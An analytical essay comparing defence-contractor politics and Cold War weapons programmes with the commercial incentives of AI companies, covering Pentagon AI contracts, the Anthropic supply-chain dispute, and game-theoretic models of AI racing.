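The economist William Rogerson had a more favourable explanation of why contractors earn so much in production. In *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (1989), he argued that the profit on building a weapon is a prize for having designed the best one. The government wants good designs but cannot easily write a contract that pays for a good idea, so it has to pay for them through production instead.

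*The Mechanisms and Value of Competition* (Dominy, Arnold et al., 2013) explains how contractors can still profit when the government bases prices on costs. The government buys a weapon in yearly batches, each at a fixed price, and a company that finds a cheaper way to build a batch keeps the saving. The government offers less once it learns the true cost, but it negotiates each batch before the results of the last one are in, so the company keeps benefiting for a while. A company has to win only one competition to secure years or even decades of this work.

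Rogerson estimated the size of the prizes from share prices. If two companies have an equal chance of a prize worth $1,000 million, investors should add $500 million to the value of each before the decision. When the government announces the winner, one company gains $500 million and the other loses $500 million, and the two changes together equal the prize. He applied the method to twelve major aerospace projects and found large prizes. The method is more likely to understate a prize than to exaggerate it. If investors give one company a probability p of winning a prize P, the two changes add up on average to

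4p(1 − p)P

which equals P when the odds are even but only 0.64P when one company is an 80 per cent favourite, because investors have already priced in much of the result.

*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) found something similar on a much larger scale by matching $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to listed companies. When a company won a research contract, its market value rose on average by 19 times what the contract could bring in. Most of the gain went to large firms that could also do the production, and firms spent their own money on research to win production work that nobody else could bid for. This effect has weakened as policy changes have separated research contracts from production.

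If Rogerson is right that high profits serve as prizes, they don't prove that contractors have captured the Pentagon. But companies will still race for those prizes as long as the government funds them. Dominy and colleagues add that prizes motivate contractors only if the government can take them away by cancelling the programme, buying fewer units or bringing in a second producer. A contractor that makes its programme impossible to cancel therefore loses its reason to perform well.

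### Spreading the work

Contractors can make a programme hard to cancel by placing subcontracts in many electoral districts. The Hoover Institution (2024) describes giant firms that buy parts from hundreds of small companies, providing jobs in many politicians' home districts.

A contractor can win a House vote for a weapon that costs more than it is worth by placing a small share of the work in just over half the districts. Suppose a weapon costs $4 billion a year and provides security worth $3 billion. If both are split evenly among the 435 House districts, each district pays about $9.2 million and gets security worth $6.9 million. A member who counts local contracts as pure gain will vote for the weapon if the district receives more than $2.3 million of work. A majority is 218 districts, so about $500 million of work, an eighth of the budget, is enough to win the vote.

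Ideology seems to influence legislators' votes on weapons more than local contracts do. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony found this in Senate votes on missile defence between 1968 and 1970, and Kenneth Mayer's *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) reached a similar conclusion about weapons votes more generally. *The Political Economy of Rising Defense Costs* (Reilly, 2024) cites work that found more local influence on other defence decisions. James Lindsay found it strongest in votes about military bases, which bring a district more concentrated benefits. Congress gave itself so much power to obstruct base closures that none took place between early 1979 and 1985. Thomas Carsey and Barry Rundquist found that members with military interests at home tend to join the House defence committees, and that their districts then receive more contracts.

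These findings are compatible because a few committed members on the right committee can keep a programme in the budget without changing anybody else's vote, so studies of votes by the whole chamber may miss much of the influence. Spreading the work across many states does not always protect a programme when a president objects. Lockheed said that the F-22 fighter had suppliers in 44 states, but in July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 against buying more after President Obama threatened a veto. Spending has not simply followed jobs either. Hartung's *Shutting Down the War Machine* reports that direct employment in arms production has fallen from three million to 1.1 million over 30 years, despite a soaring Pentagon budget.

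### The contractor nobody rescued

The government does not always look after its big contractors. Curtiss-Wright, which made aircraft, engines and propellers, was the second-largest American contractor of the Second World War. In 1948 the Air Force cancelled its order for the company's new jet fighter, and Curtiss-Wright soon closed its aircraft division. It then fell behind in jet engines, and the services bought from General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. Eugene Gholz argued in the Journal of Cold War Studies in 2000 that the company declined because it did not offer the technology the military wanted, and that its size and connections could not make up for this.

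Gholz and Harvey Sapolsky, another specialist in defence politics, think that what the United States buys depends on how competing interests balance at the time, and that neither strategic need nor a single military-industrial complex dictates it. Companies want orders, each service wants its own kind of weapon, and legislators want different things for different places. They also see merit in this arrangement. Sapolsky, Gholz and Kaufman (1999), in *Security Lessons from the Cold War*, credit the institutions of that period with letting the country prevail without giving up its way of life.

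Hot Air's *Trump, Ike, and the myth of the military-industrial complex* (2020) quotes a former Senate staff director's count of 107 major defence firms at the end of the Cold War and five by the end of the 1990s. Most of the missing firms merged, and a merger can close a company's headquarters without closing its production lines. The Fort Worth plant that built the B-58 and then the F-111 now belongs to Lockheed Martin and builds the F-35. The drop in the number of firms may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that contractors can't keep programmes going.

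The Curtiss-Wright case is consistent with Kurth's argument, which was about the 1960s, when fewer companies could do the work. In 1948 the Air Force had plenty of other aircraft makers to choose from. A contractor's influence over the government seems to depend mostly on how hard the contractor is to replace, and AI companies are unusual in this respect.

### What the Pentagon buys from AI companies

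In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes of military and administrative uses of their models. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed with OpenAI, the first of the four.

Having four suppliers with similar products protects the buyer if one fails, as the parallel teams on Polaris did. It also weakens the methods aerospace companies used to keep their programmes going. Each laboratory releases a new model every few months and the buyer can switch, so no company is the only one equipped to build the next batch. The companies also had no need to underbid on development, since they develop the models for civilian customers at their own expense. Arms makers rarely do that. Acquisition Talk (2021) reports that firms such as Lockheed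 and Northrop have spent only about 2 per cent of sales on their own research since the 1960s. Northrop made an exception in the 1980s for the F-20 fighter, whose cost grew to 12 per cent of the company's sales, and it never sold one.

Palantir, which supplies software for analysing data and choosing targets, is much closer to a traditional contractor. In the summer of 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with the company, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Replacing Palantir would mean replacing the system soldiers use to get their data, so its position is similar to that of a sole producer.

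Anduril and other defence firms funded by venture capital are somewhere in between. They build drones and other weapons with investors' money before they have a buyer, the same risk Northrop took with the F-20. In 2024 Anduril beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to one of two Air Force contracts for a drone that flies alongside fighters. Its success shows that outsiders can win contracts, but its investors bought in at prices that assume years of growth, so it has at least as much reason as Lockheed to argue that the country needs more weapons.

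The sums show how far the comparison with arms makers holds. The AI companies' shares in this table count only the 2025 awards and assume that the Pentagon pays the full ceiling.

| Company | Revenue | From government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $71 billion (2024) | US government sales | 73% |
| Palantir | $4.5 billion (2025) | all government sales | 54% |
| OpenAI | about $13 billion (2025) | up to $200 million over one year | 1.5% |
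| Anthropic | $14 billion a year (rate in February 2026) | up to $100 million a year for two years | 0.7% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | about $400 billion (2025) | up to $200 million | 0.05% |

Lockheed could not survive losing its government orders, but losing its award would barely affect Alphabet. xAI is harder to place because it had far less revenue of its own than the others and, in February 2026, merged with SpaceX, which has large military and space contracts.

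### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement led to a fight over who decides how the military may use a model. The company refused to allow its model to be used for autonomous weapons, because it said AI was not yet reliable enough, or for mass surveillance of people in the United States, which it said violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. After months of negotiation, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it.

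Anthropic sued over its two designations as a supply chain risk, and the courts split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it was reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

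In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain.

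The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. Tank makers do not tell the Army where it may drive, and a commander needs to know that a system will work in combat. But unlike a tank maker, the maker of an AI model may know better than the buyer when its product is likely to fail.

### Can a supplier hold out when the buyer has others?

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which gave the Pentagon a second supplier on terms closer to the ones it wanted. Sam Altman said the agreement kept human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on mass domestic surveillance, but it allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes.

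If any one of several suppliers can do the job, a limit on use holds only when all of them insist on it. If four companies each had an even chance of refusing a request and decided independently, the chance that all four would refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. Their decisions are not independent, and what happened to Anthropic probably made the other three less likely to refuse. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department.

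*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another company, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing. Losing the contract was a much smaller threat than the punishment. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic says the designation cost it billions in lost business, because the label and the order to contractors frightened off other customers. Government contracts are too small to make the big AI companies race, but a government that can influence their private customers has far more power over them than its own purchases would give it.

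Anthropic did hold out. A company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its sales could hardly have done so. But Anthropic held out only over how one customer used the model, and it kept developing new models and selling them to everyone else. A company that slowed its development would eventually have a worse model to offer all its customers, and they can also switch.

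## What happened to weapons programmes when the foreign threat faded

American officials have several times learned that the threat behind a weapons programme was gone or was smaller than they had thought. Four episodes between 1944 and the late 1990s come closest to testing what happens when a rival disappears. None is a clean test, because some other enemy or danger remained each time, so it matters exactly which justification no longer held and who wanted to continue the programme anyway.

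### The Manhattan Project after November 1944

Britain began research on an atomic bomb soon after the Second World War broke out, and the work later moved to the United States and became part of the Manhattan Project. The scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the British team and moved with it to the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944, recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that they reasoned Hitler would not dare to use a bomb if the Allies could answer at once with their own.

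German officials had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and never set up an industrial programme to make one. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Manhattan Project's leaders kept worrying because the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, sent a team called the Alsos Mission into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. After Strasbourg fell in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers there showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind in reactor research. In the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Goudsmit calls the evidence irrefutable and points out that it came eight months before the first American test.

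The American atomic bomb project did not slow down after news that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos hurried through the first half of 1945 to prepare for the first test, which took place on 16 July, more than two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009). In an interview in *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life, he said he had stayed in case the Germans found a short cut, and resigned when he learned that they had given up. Security officials had a thick dossier accusing him of spying, and he could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

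Rotblat's 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project" described why other scientists stayed on the Manhattan Project. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others agreed that the work should have stopped when the German danger ended, but feared for their careers. The only reason that involved a foreign enemy was some scientists' belief that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan.

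The war with Japan also makes this episode hard to interpret. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, before the Alsos team reached Strasbourg, that they might use the bomb against Japan. American officials did not seriously fear a Japanese bomb, so the purpose had changed from deterring a nuclear rival to defeating an enemy that had no such weapon. Some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union too. According to The Independent, Rotblat said he had heard General Groves remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This account depends on Rotblat's memory, but Groves told a hearing in 1954 that within weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy.

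Officials also faced pressure at home. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the government's war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a bomb, and that a failure would bring relentless investigation after the war. He added that even eminent scientists may continue a project rather than admit that it has failed. Byrnes wanted an outside review but did not get one. His memo is good evidence that officials felt this pressure, but they would almost certainly have continued the project without it because the country was at war.

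The period after Japan's surrender is a better test, because for a year or two the United States had neither a wartime enemy nor a nuclear rival. Los Alamos stayed open, but many of its leading scientists went back to their universities, and in 1947 the country had only about a dozen bombs. Production picked up as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

### The missile gap

In the 1960 presidential election, the Democrats accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the United States from Soviet territory. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* explains that photographs from U-2 spy planes had already shown that the Soviet force was much smaller than the Democrats claimed, but the administration could not say so without revealing the flights.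 The secret estimates were less settled than this account suggests, since the agencies' 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 ranged from 50 missiles to 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

In September 1961, drawing on new evidence, much of it from satellites, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated in a top-secret joint report that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 long-range ballistic missile launchers. The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the estimate.

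| Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

By then the Kennedy administration had already doubled the planned production rate of the Minuteman, the new American ICBM, to 60 a month. A few days after the new estimate, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed 900 Minutemen in underground silos and 100 mobile ones by 1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 mobile. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, had objected in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that cuts so far below what the services recommended were not justified.

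McNamara calculated that the Air Force and Navy proposals together would cost about $10 billion more than his own over five years and add very little. Under his middle assumptions, either his force or theirs would destroy 79 per cent of Soviet urban industry in 1967 after absorbing a Soviet attack. The services also disagreed with each other, as Halperin's theory would predict. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force recommended 600 silo-based Minutemen and no Polaris missiles, while the Navy recommended 160 Polaris missiles and at most 100 Minutemen.

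He defended building 1,000 Minuteman missiles partly as a hedge, since the Soviet Union might still build a large force. But he also said that he would learn of a Soviet build-up in time to expand the programme, and that a new silo-based missile would take about 26 months to deliver. If so, there was less need to build the hedge in advance.

Carl Kaysen, an economist who had worked on Kennedy's national security staff, examined the plan again in October 1963, in a note that the U.S. State Department has published. The goal was then 1,200 Minuteman missiles by 1969. He compared the missile forces in three successive plans with the reasons officials gave for them.

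| Plan | Main justification | US long-range missiles planned | Urgent Soviet targets expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | Destroying Soviet forces in a controlled way | 1,987 | 1,225 |
| 1962, for 1968 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 848 |
| 1963, for 1969 | Assured destruction of Soviet society | 1,972 | 750 |

The number of missiles hardly changed, although the justification for it changed every year. Over two years, the number of missiles per urgent target rose from 1.6 to 2.6. Kaysen suggested that McNamara might have judged these numbers to be "the minimum the Services will accept".

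Kaysen also tested the claim that 950 Minutemen would be too few. Under expected conditions, 950 would kill 68 per cent of the Soviet population and 1,200 would kill 71 per cent. The gap widened to five points, 25 per cent against 30, only if six things all went badly for the United States at once, such as unreliable American missiles and strong Soviet defences. Even if each of the six were as likely as the expected outcome, which Kaysen thought too generous to the pessimists, the chance of all six together would be

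(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

or less than 2 per cent. Dropping the extra 250 missiles would have saved about a billion dollars over five years, but only $50 million of that in the next budget. Kaysen decided not to press the point, partly because he did not want to give "Goldwaterism" a target. Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator who accused the administration of weakness, was preparing to run for president.

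The journalist David Halberstam later described a conversation in which Kennedy's advisers said that 450 missiles would do as much as 950. McNamara agreed, but told the president that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". The story is second-hand, though it fits Kaysen's suspicion. In November 1963 McNamara turned down a lower figure from the Bureau of the Budget (Keeny, 1963, *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963*). He fixed the force at 1,000 the following year, according to *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole, 2013).

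Domestic pressure seems to have set a minimum number of missiles, and McNamara a maximum well below what the Air Force wanted. The Soviet Union still mattered a great deal. In the summer of 1961 it was in a dangerous confrontation with the United States over Berlin, and the joint estimate projected that the Soviet force would grow. By mid-1972, Poole notes, the Soviet Union had 1,618 ICBM launchers in service or under construction, against 1,054 American ones. Some of that build-up may have been a response to the Minuteman, but Poole doubts that this explains all of it, because the Soviets kept building well past the number they needed to deter an attack.

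### Several warheads on one missile

Kurth's follow-on pattern did not explain MIRV well. A MIRVed missile carries a small manoeuvring platform, called a bus, which changes course slightly before it releases each warhead. Engineers first wanted the bus to space warheads and decoys precisely, so that Soviet defences could not tell them apart, and then found that a small modification would let it aim each warhead at a different place. Three contractors paid for their own studies of the bus, and in August 1963 Autonetics, which made Minuteman's guidance system, submitted an unsolicited design.

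The main public reason for MIRV was Soviet missile defence. Advisers to the Air Force thought such defences were inevitable, and in 1965 the Soviet Union began work on interceptors powerful enough to destroy all three warheads of a Polaris missile, which travelled close together. A Pentagon study that year concluded that several small warheads were the best way to get through these defences. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended spending $3.2 billion over five years on Poseidon, a MIRVed missile for submarines, and putting MIRVs on 400 Minutemen. The first squadron of MIRVed Minutemen, called Minuteman III, was ready in December 1970.

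On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The United States had 1,710 long-range missiles on land and at sea. Even if each of 200 Soviet interceptors had stopped one missile, more than seven in eight would have got through. A Soviet first strike would have left fewer missiles to retaliate with, but the case for MIRV (several separately targeted warheads on one missile) as a way past missile defences was now much weaker. The United States went on to install 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, finishing in 1975, and to convert 31 submarines to carry Poseidon, with about ten warheads on most missiles.

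Officials had reasonable grounds to continue with MIRVs. Either country could leave the treaty on six months' notice, but missiles take years to build. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers with the Soviet Union ahead, so adding warheads was the obvious way for the United States to compensate. MIRVs also let the military cover more targets, which McNamara had valued from early on.

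Domestic bargaining also played a part. The pressure came mostly from the Pentagon, although the theory would also predict pressure from Congress. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons, but President Nixon went ahead with MIRV. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress in 1972 that he could support the agreements with Moscow only if it also paid for a new missile submarine and a new bomber.

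The Soviet Union began flight-testing MIRVs in 1973, and within a few years American planners worried that they could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's chief negotiator, said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. The treaty had removed one reason for the American programme, but the Soviet offensive force was still growing. The episode therefore shows how readily a programme can switch justifications, but it is weak evidence about whether one could continue without a rival.

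### American weapons buying after the Cold War

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the closest precedent for a rival's disappearance. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, dates the peak of the American defence budget to 1985 and reports a 17 per cent fall in defence spending under President George H. W. Bush, followed by a real cut of almost 8 per cent in Clinton's first budget. Procurement, the money for buying new equipment, fell much further, and by 1997 it was about two-thirds below its 1985 level after inflation. Nuclear forces also shrank, from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to 11,000 in 1994.

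American procurement began to fall four years before the Berlin Wall opened, largely because Congress was trying to reduce the budget deficit, so the vanishing threat cannot explain the whole decline. The drop in procurement also overstates how far the demand for weapons fell. A country that keeps 100 aircraft, each lasting 20 years, buys five a year. If it decides that it needs only 70, it can buy none for six years while the old ones retire, and afterwards it has to buy 3.5 a year. A 30 per cent cut in the fleet therefore shows up at first as a 100 per cent cut in purchases. Procurement rose again from about $43 billion in 1997 to more than $60 billion in 2001, before the attacks of 11 September gave the country a new enemy. The military needed to replace ageing equipment, and contractors and legislators supported the spending.

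In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the large contractors to a dinner, later known as the Last Supper, and told them that the shrinking budget could not support them all. The Pentagon then paid part of the cost of their mergers. Mullins argues that many of the mergers would have happened anyway, because the rest of American industry was also consolidating. Between 1990 and 2001 the number of government plants and arsenals making ammunition fell from 28 to 13, and the number of contractors' plants fell from 163 to 69. From Kurth's follow-on and bail-out patterns, we would expect more of them to have survived.

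Some programmes survived attempts to end them. The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel it in 1989 because of its cost and repeatedly left it out of the budget, but Congress restored the money each time. Bell was developing the aircraft in Texas and Boeing in Pennsylvania, and members from both states led the campaign to save it, with strong support from the Marine Corps. In 1992 the government's chief auditor found that Cheney was unlawfully withholding money that Congress had voted for it. The V-22 entered service in 2007, and the military has bought more than 400. Its survival is only limited evidence that domestic interests can sustain a programme without a foreign threat, because the Marines wanted it to replace helicopters from the Vietnam War, a need that did not depend on the Soviet Union.

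The Seawolf submarine is a better test, because the Navy designed it to hunt advanced Soviet submarines and planned to buy 29. In January 1992 Bush asked Congress to stop at one. Legislators from Connecticut, where Electric Boat was building it, fought for more, and Clinton backed them while campaigning there. Congress paid for a second. The Clinton administration later bought a third, mainly to keep the shipyard's workforce together until the next class of submarine was ready. Local interests therefore won two submarines that the Pentagon had tried to cancel, but 26 of the planned 29 were never built.

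The B-2 bomber had lost even more of its purpose, because the Air Force had wanted it to fly through Soviet air defences in a nuclear war. Cheney cut the planned order from 132 to 75 in 1990, and Bush reduced it to 20 in 1992. In 1995 seven former defence secretaries, including Cheney, urged Clinton to keep the production line open. Northrop offered more bombers at less than $600 million each. *Sustaining Critical Sectors of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Watts and Harrison, 2011) gives an average cost of over $2 billion for the whole programme. The government had already paid for the design and the tools, so any further aircraft would cost less than that average. The Pentagon did not want more, and Clinton agreed only to convert a test aircraft, which brought the total to 21.

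The F-22 fighter falls between these cases. Eland (2001), in *Defense Reform Is Dead*, complained that the Pentagon was putting it into production although the Soviet aircraft it was meant to fight had never materialized. The Air Force had once planned to buy 750, but the 2009 Senate vote held its fleet to 187.

The weapons laboratories did better than any of these programmes. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. In 1995 a government advisory panel recommended moving Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos over time, arguing that one design laboratory would be enough. Clinton kept both open and gave them the new job of using experiments and supercomputers to check that old warheads still worked. There were sound technical arguments for having two teams check each other's work, and the laboratories also had many supporters in Congress.

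### What carries over to a commercial technology

Across these episodes, domestic interests were much better at saving particular programmes than at holding up total spending. Legislators from Connecticut wanted submarines and those from Texas wanted the V-22, but few had a strong stake in the overall budget, and the money that saved one weapon often came from another. For weapons, then, the evidence supports the claim that domestic incentives exist but counts against the claim that they outweigh foreign rivalry. It does not show how much spending domestic pressure, the g in Richardson's equation, could sustain alone, because in the 1990s the Pentagon was also planning for possible wars with Iraq and North Korea.

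Of these lessons, the fall in total spending applies least well to AI. Watts and Harrison stress that the government is both the regulator and the only customer of the American defence industry, so when it cut its orders, no other buyer could replace them. AI companies, by contrast, sell mostly to businesses and consumers.

Weapons programmes that survived after 1991 usually did so by slowing down. The Clinton administration kept them alive by stretching their schedules, which suited contractors reasonably well because a production line with few orders was far better than a closed one. The V-22 entered service 18 years after its first flight. Domestic interests kept programmes going in the 1990s without making anyone race. AI companies may not be able to slow down in this way, because their customers can switch to a better model. Whether they would keep up their pace without a threat from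 China depends on how they compete with one another, so it cannot be inferred from the weapons record.

Kaysen compared the size of a weapons programme with the threat it was meant to meet, year by year, and found that the programme stayed the same size while the threat shrank. Anyone could do the same for AI by comparing the planned spending of American companies and agencies with successive estimates of how far behind Chinese companies are. If planned spending keeps growing whether the estimated gap widens or narrows, the gap is probably not driving it.

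## Why AI companies race one another

Suppose two AI companies are preparing similar models. Each can be careful, spending as much time on testing and security as it thinks wise, or fast. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists the first company's payoff first.

| | Second company careful | Second company fast |
|---|---|---|
| **First company careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **First company fast** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

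If the second company is careful, the first earns 6 by being careful and 8 by being fast. If the second is fast, the first earns 2 by being careful and 4 by being fast. Going fast earns more in both cases. The second company faces the same choice, so both go fast and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It fits the definition of AI racing, even though the table includes no foreign player.

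*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Hassabis was asked at Davos whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. But Amodei blamed China for the difficulty of pausing. He said it was very hard to reach an enforceable agreement with a geopolitical adversary, and that without such an adversary he and Hassabis could work things out between themselves.

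There is some theory on his side, because companies meet more than once. Suppose both start careful, and if either goes fast, the other goes fast from then on. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one. A company that stays careful can expect 6/(1 − δ) in total. A company that breaks away earns 8 once and 4 in every later round, or 8 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful pays at least as well when

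δ ≥ 1/2

so two companies that expect to keep competing, and can see what the other is doing, may restrain each other without any law.

A big prize at the end of the race undoes this. In a game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company with the most progress wins 100 points, and two tied companies split the prize. Unsafe choices also build up a risk that falls on whoever is ahead. If the careful companies in the table above were competing for that prize, a company that stopped being careful late in the race would gain 50 points by winning the whole prize instead of half. Its punishment would be 2 points a round for about four more rounds.

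### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The best-known model of an AI race has a prize of this kind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

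The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in ability, and skipping precautions decides the race.

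The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own safety. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

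s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if μ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues solved two more cases. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team has to stay just far enough ahead that the second would not gain by taking more risk. Its safety is then Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a close race is a dangerous one. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

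| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information generally raises the risk, because a team that does not know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. But when ability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know one another's abilities than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk if ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

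A foreign threat can enter the model by raising enmity and by adding a company to the race. An American company whose leaders think a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster has an enmity of 1. Suppose there are four American companies and one Chinese company, every company knows the others' capabilities, and fear of China keeps enmity at 1. The probability of disaster is 67 per cent. If the Chinese company vanishes and enmity falls to 0.5, the probability is still 39 per cent. Companies have a reason to cut safety whenever enmity is above zero, and a company with shareholders cares who wins. However, the model gives every pair of companies the same enmity, so it cannot describe American companies that fear China much more than one another.

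In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish their models' test scores within hours of a release, so they are much closer to the case of complete knowledge.

### What newer models changed

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers one explanation for why companies keep racing even though a disaster would hurt them too. A shared catastrophe harms every company whoever wins, so the harm cancels out when a company compares going first with going second. If a disaster is just as likely with a rival in front, dropping out makes a company no safer. The cancellation is exact only if a company's own speed has no effect on the total danger.

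*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each add to the danger by going faster but count only their own share of the harm. The companies are crossing a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if they race, they cross it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. At the pace that would be best for the three of them together, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent.

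According to Gan, impatience explains only part of the companies' speed. Companies would rather have money sooner, and Gan sets this preference at 0.25 per cent a month. Because each company counts only a third of the danger, impatience alone would make it refuse a month's delay that lowers the cumulative hazard by less than 0.75 per cent. At racing speed, another month's delay would lower the hazard by 0.083, or 8.3 per cent, so the contest for the commercial prize has to explain why companies still refuse.

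Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest that would make companies put half of their compute into research. The result therefore shows how strong the contest must be if companies race that fast, but it isn't evidence that they do. The contest also explains less of the extra risk from racing when catastrophe is less likely. Its share, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes, is 65 per cent when the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent and 44 per cent when that chance is 25 per cent.

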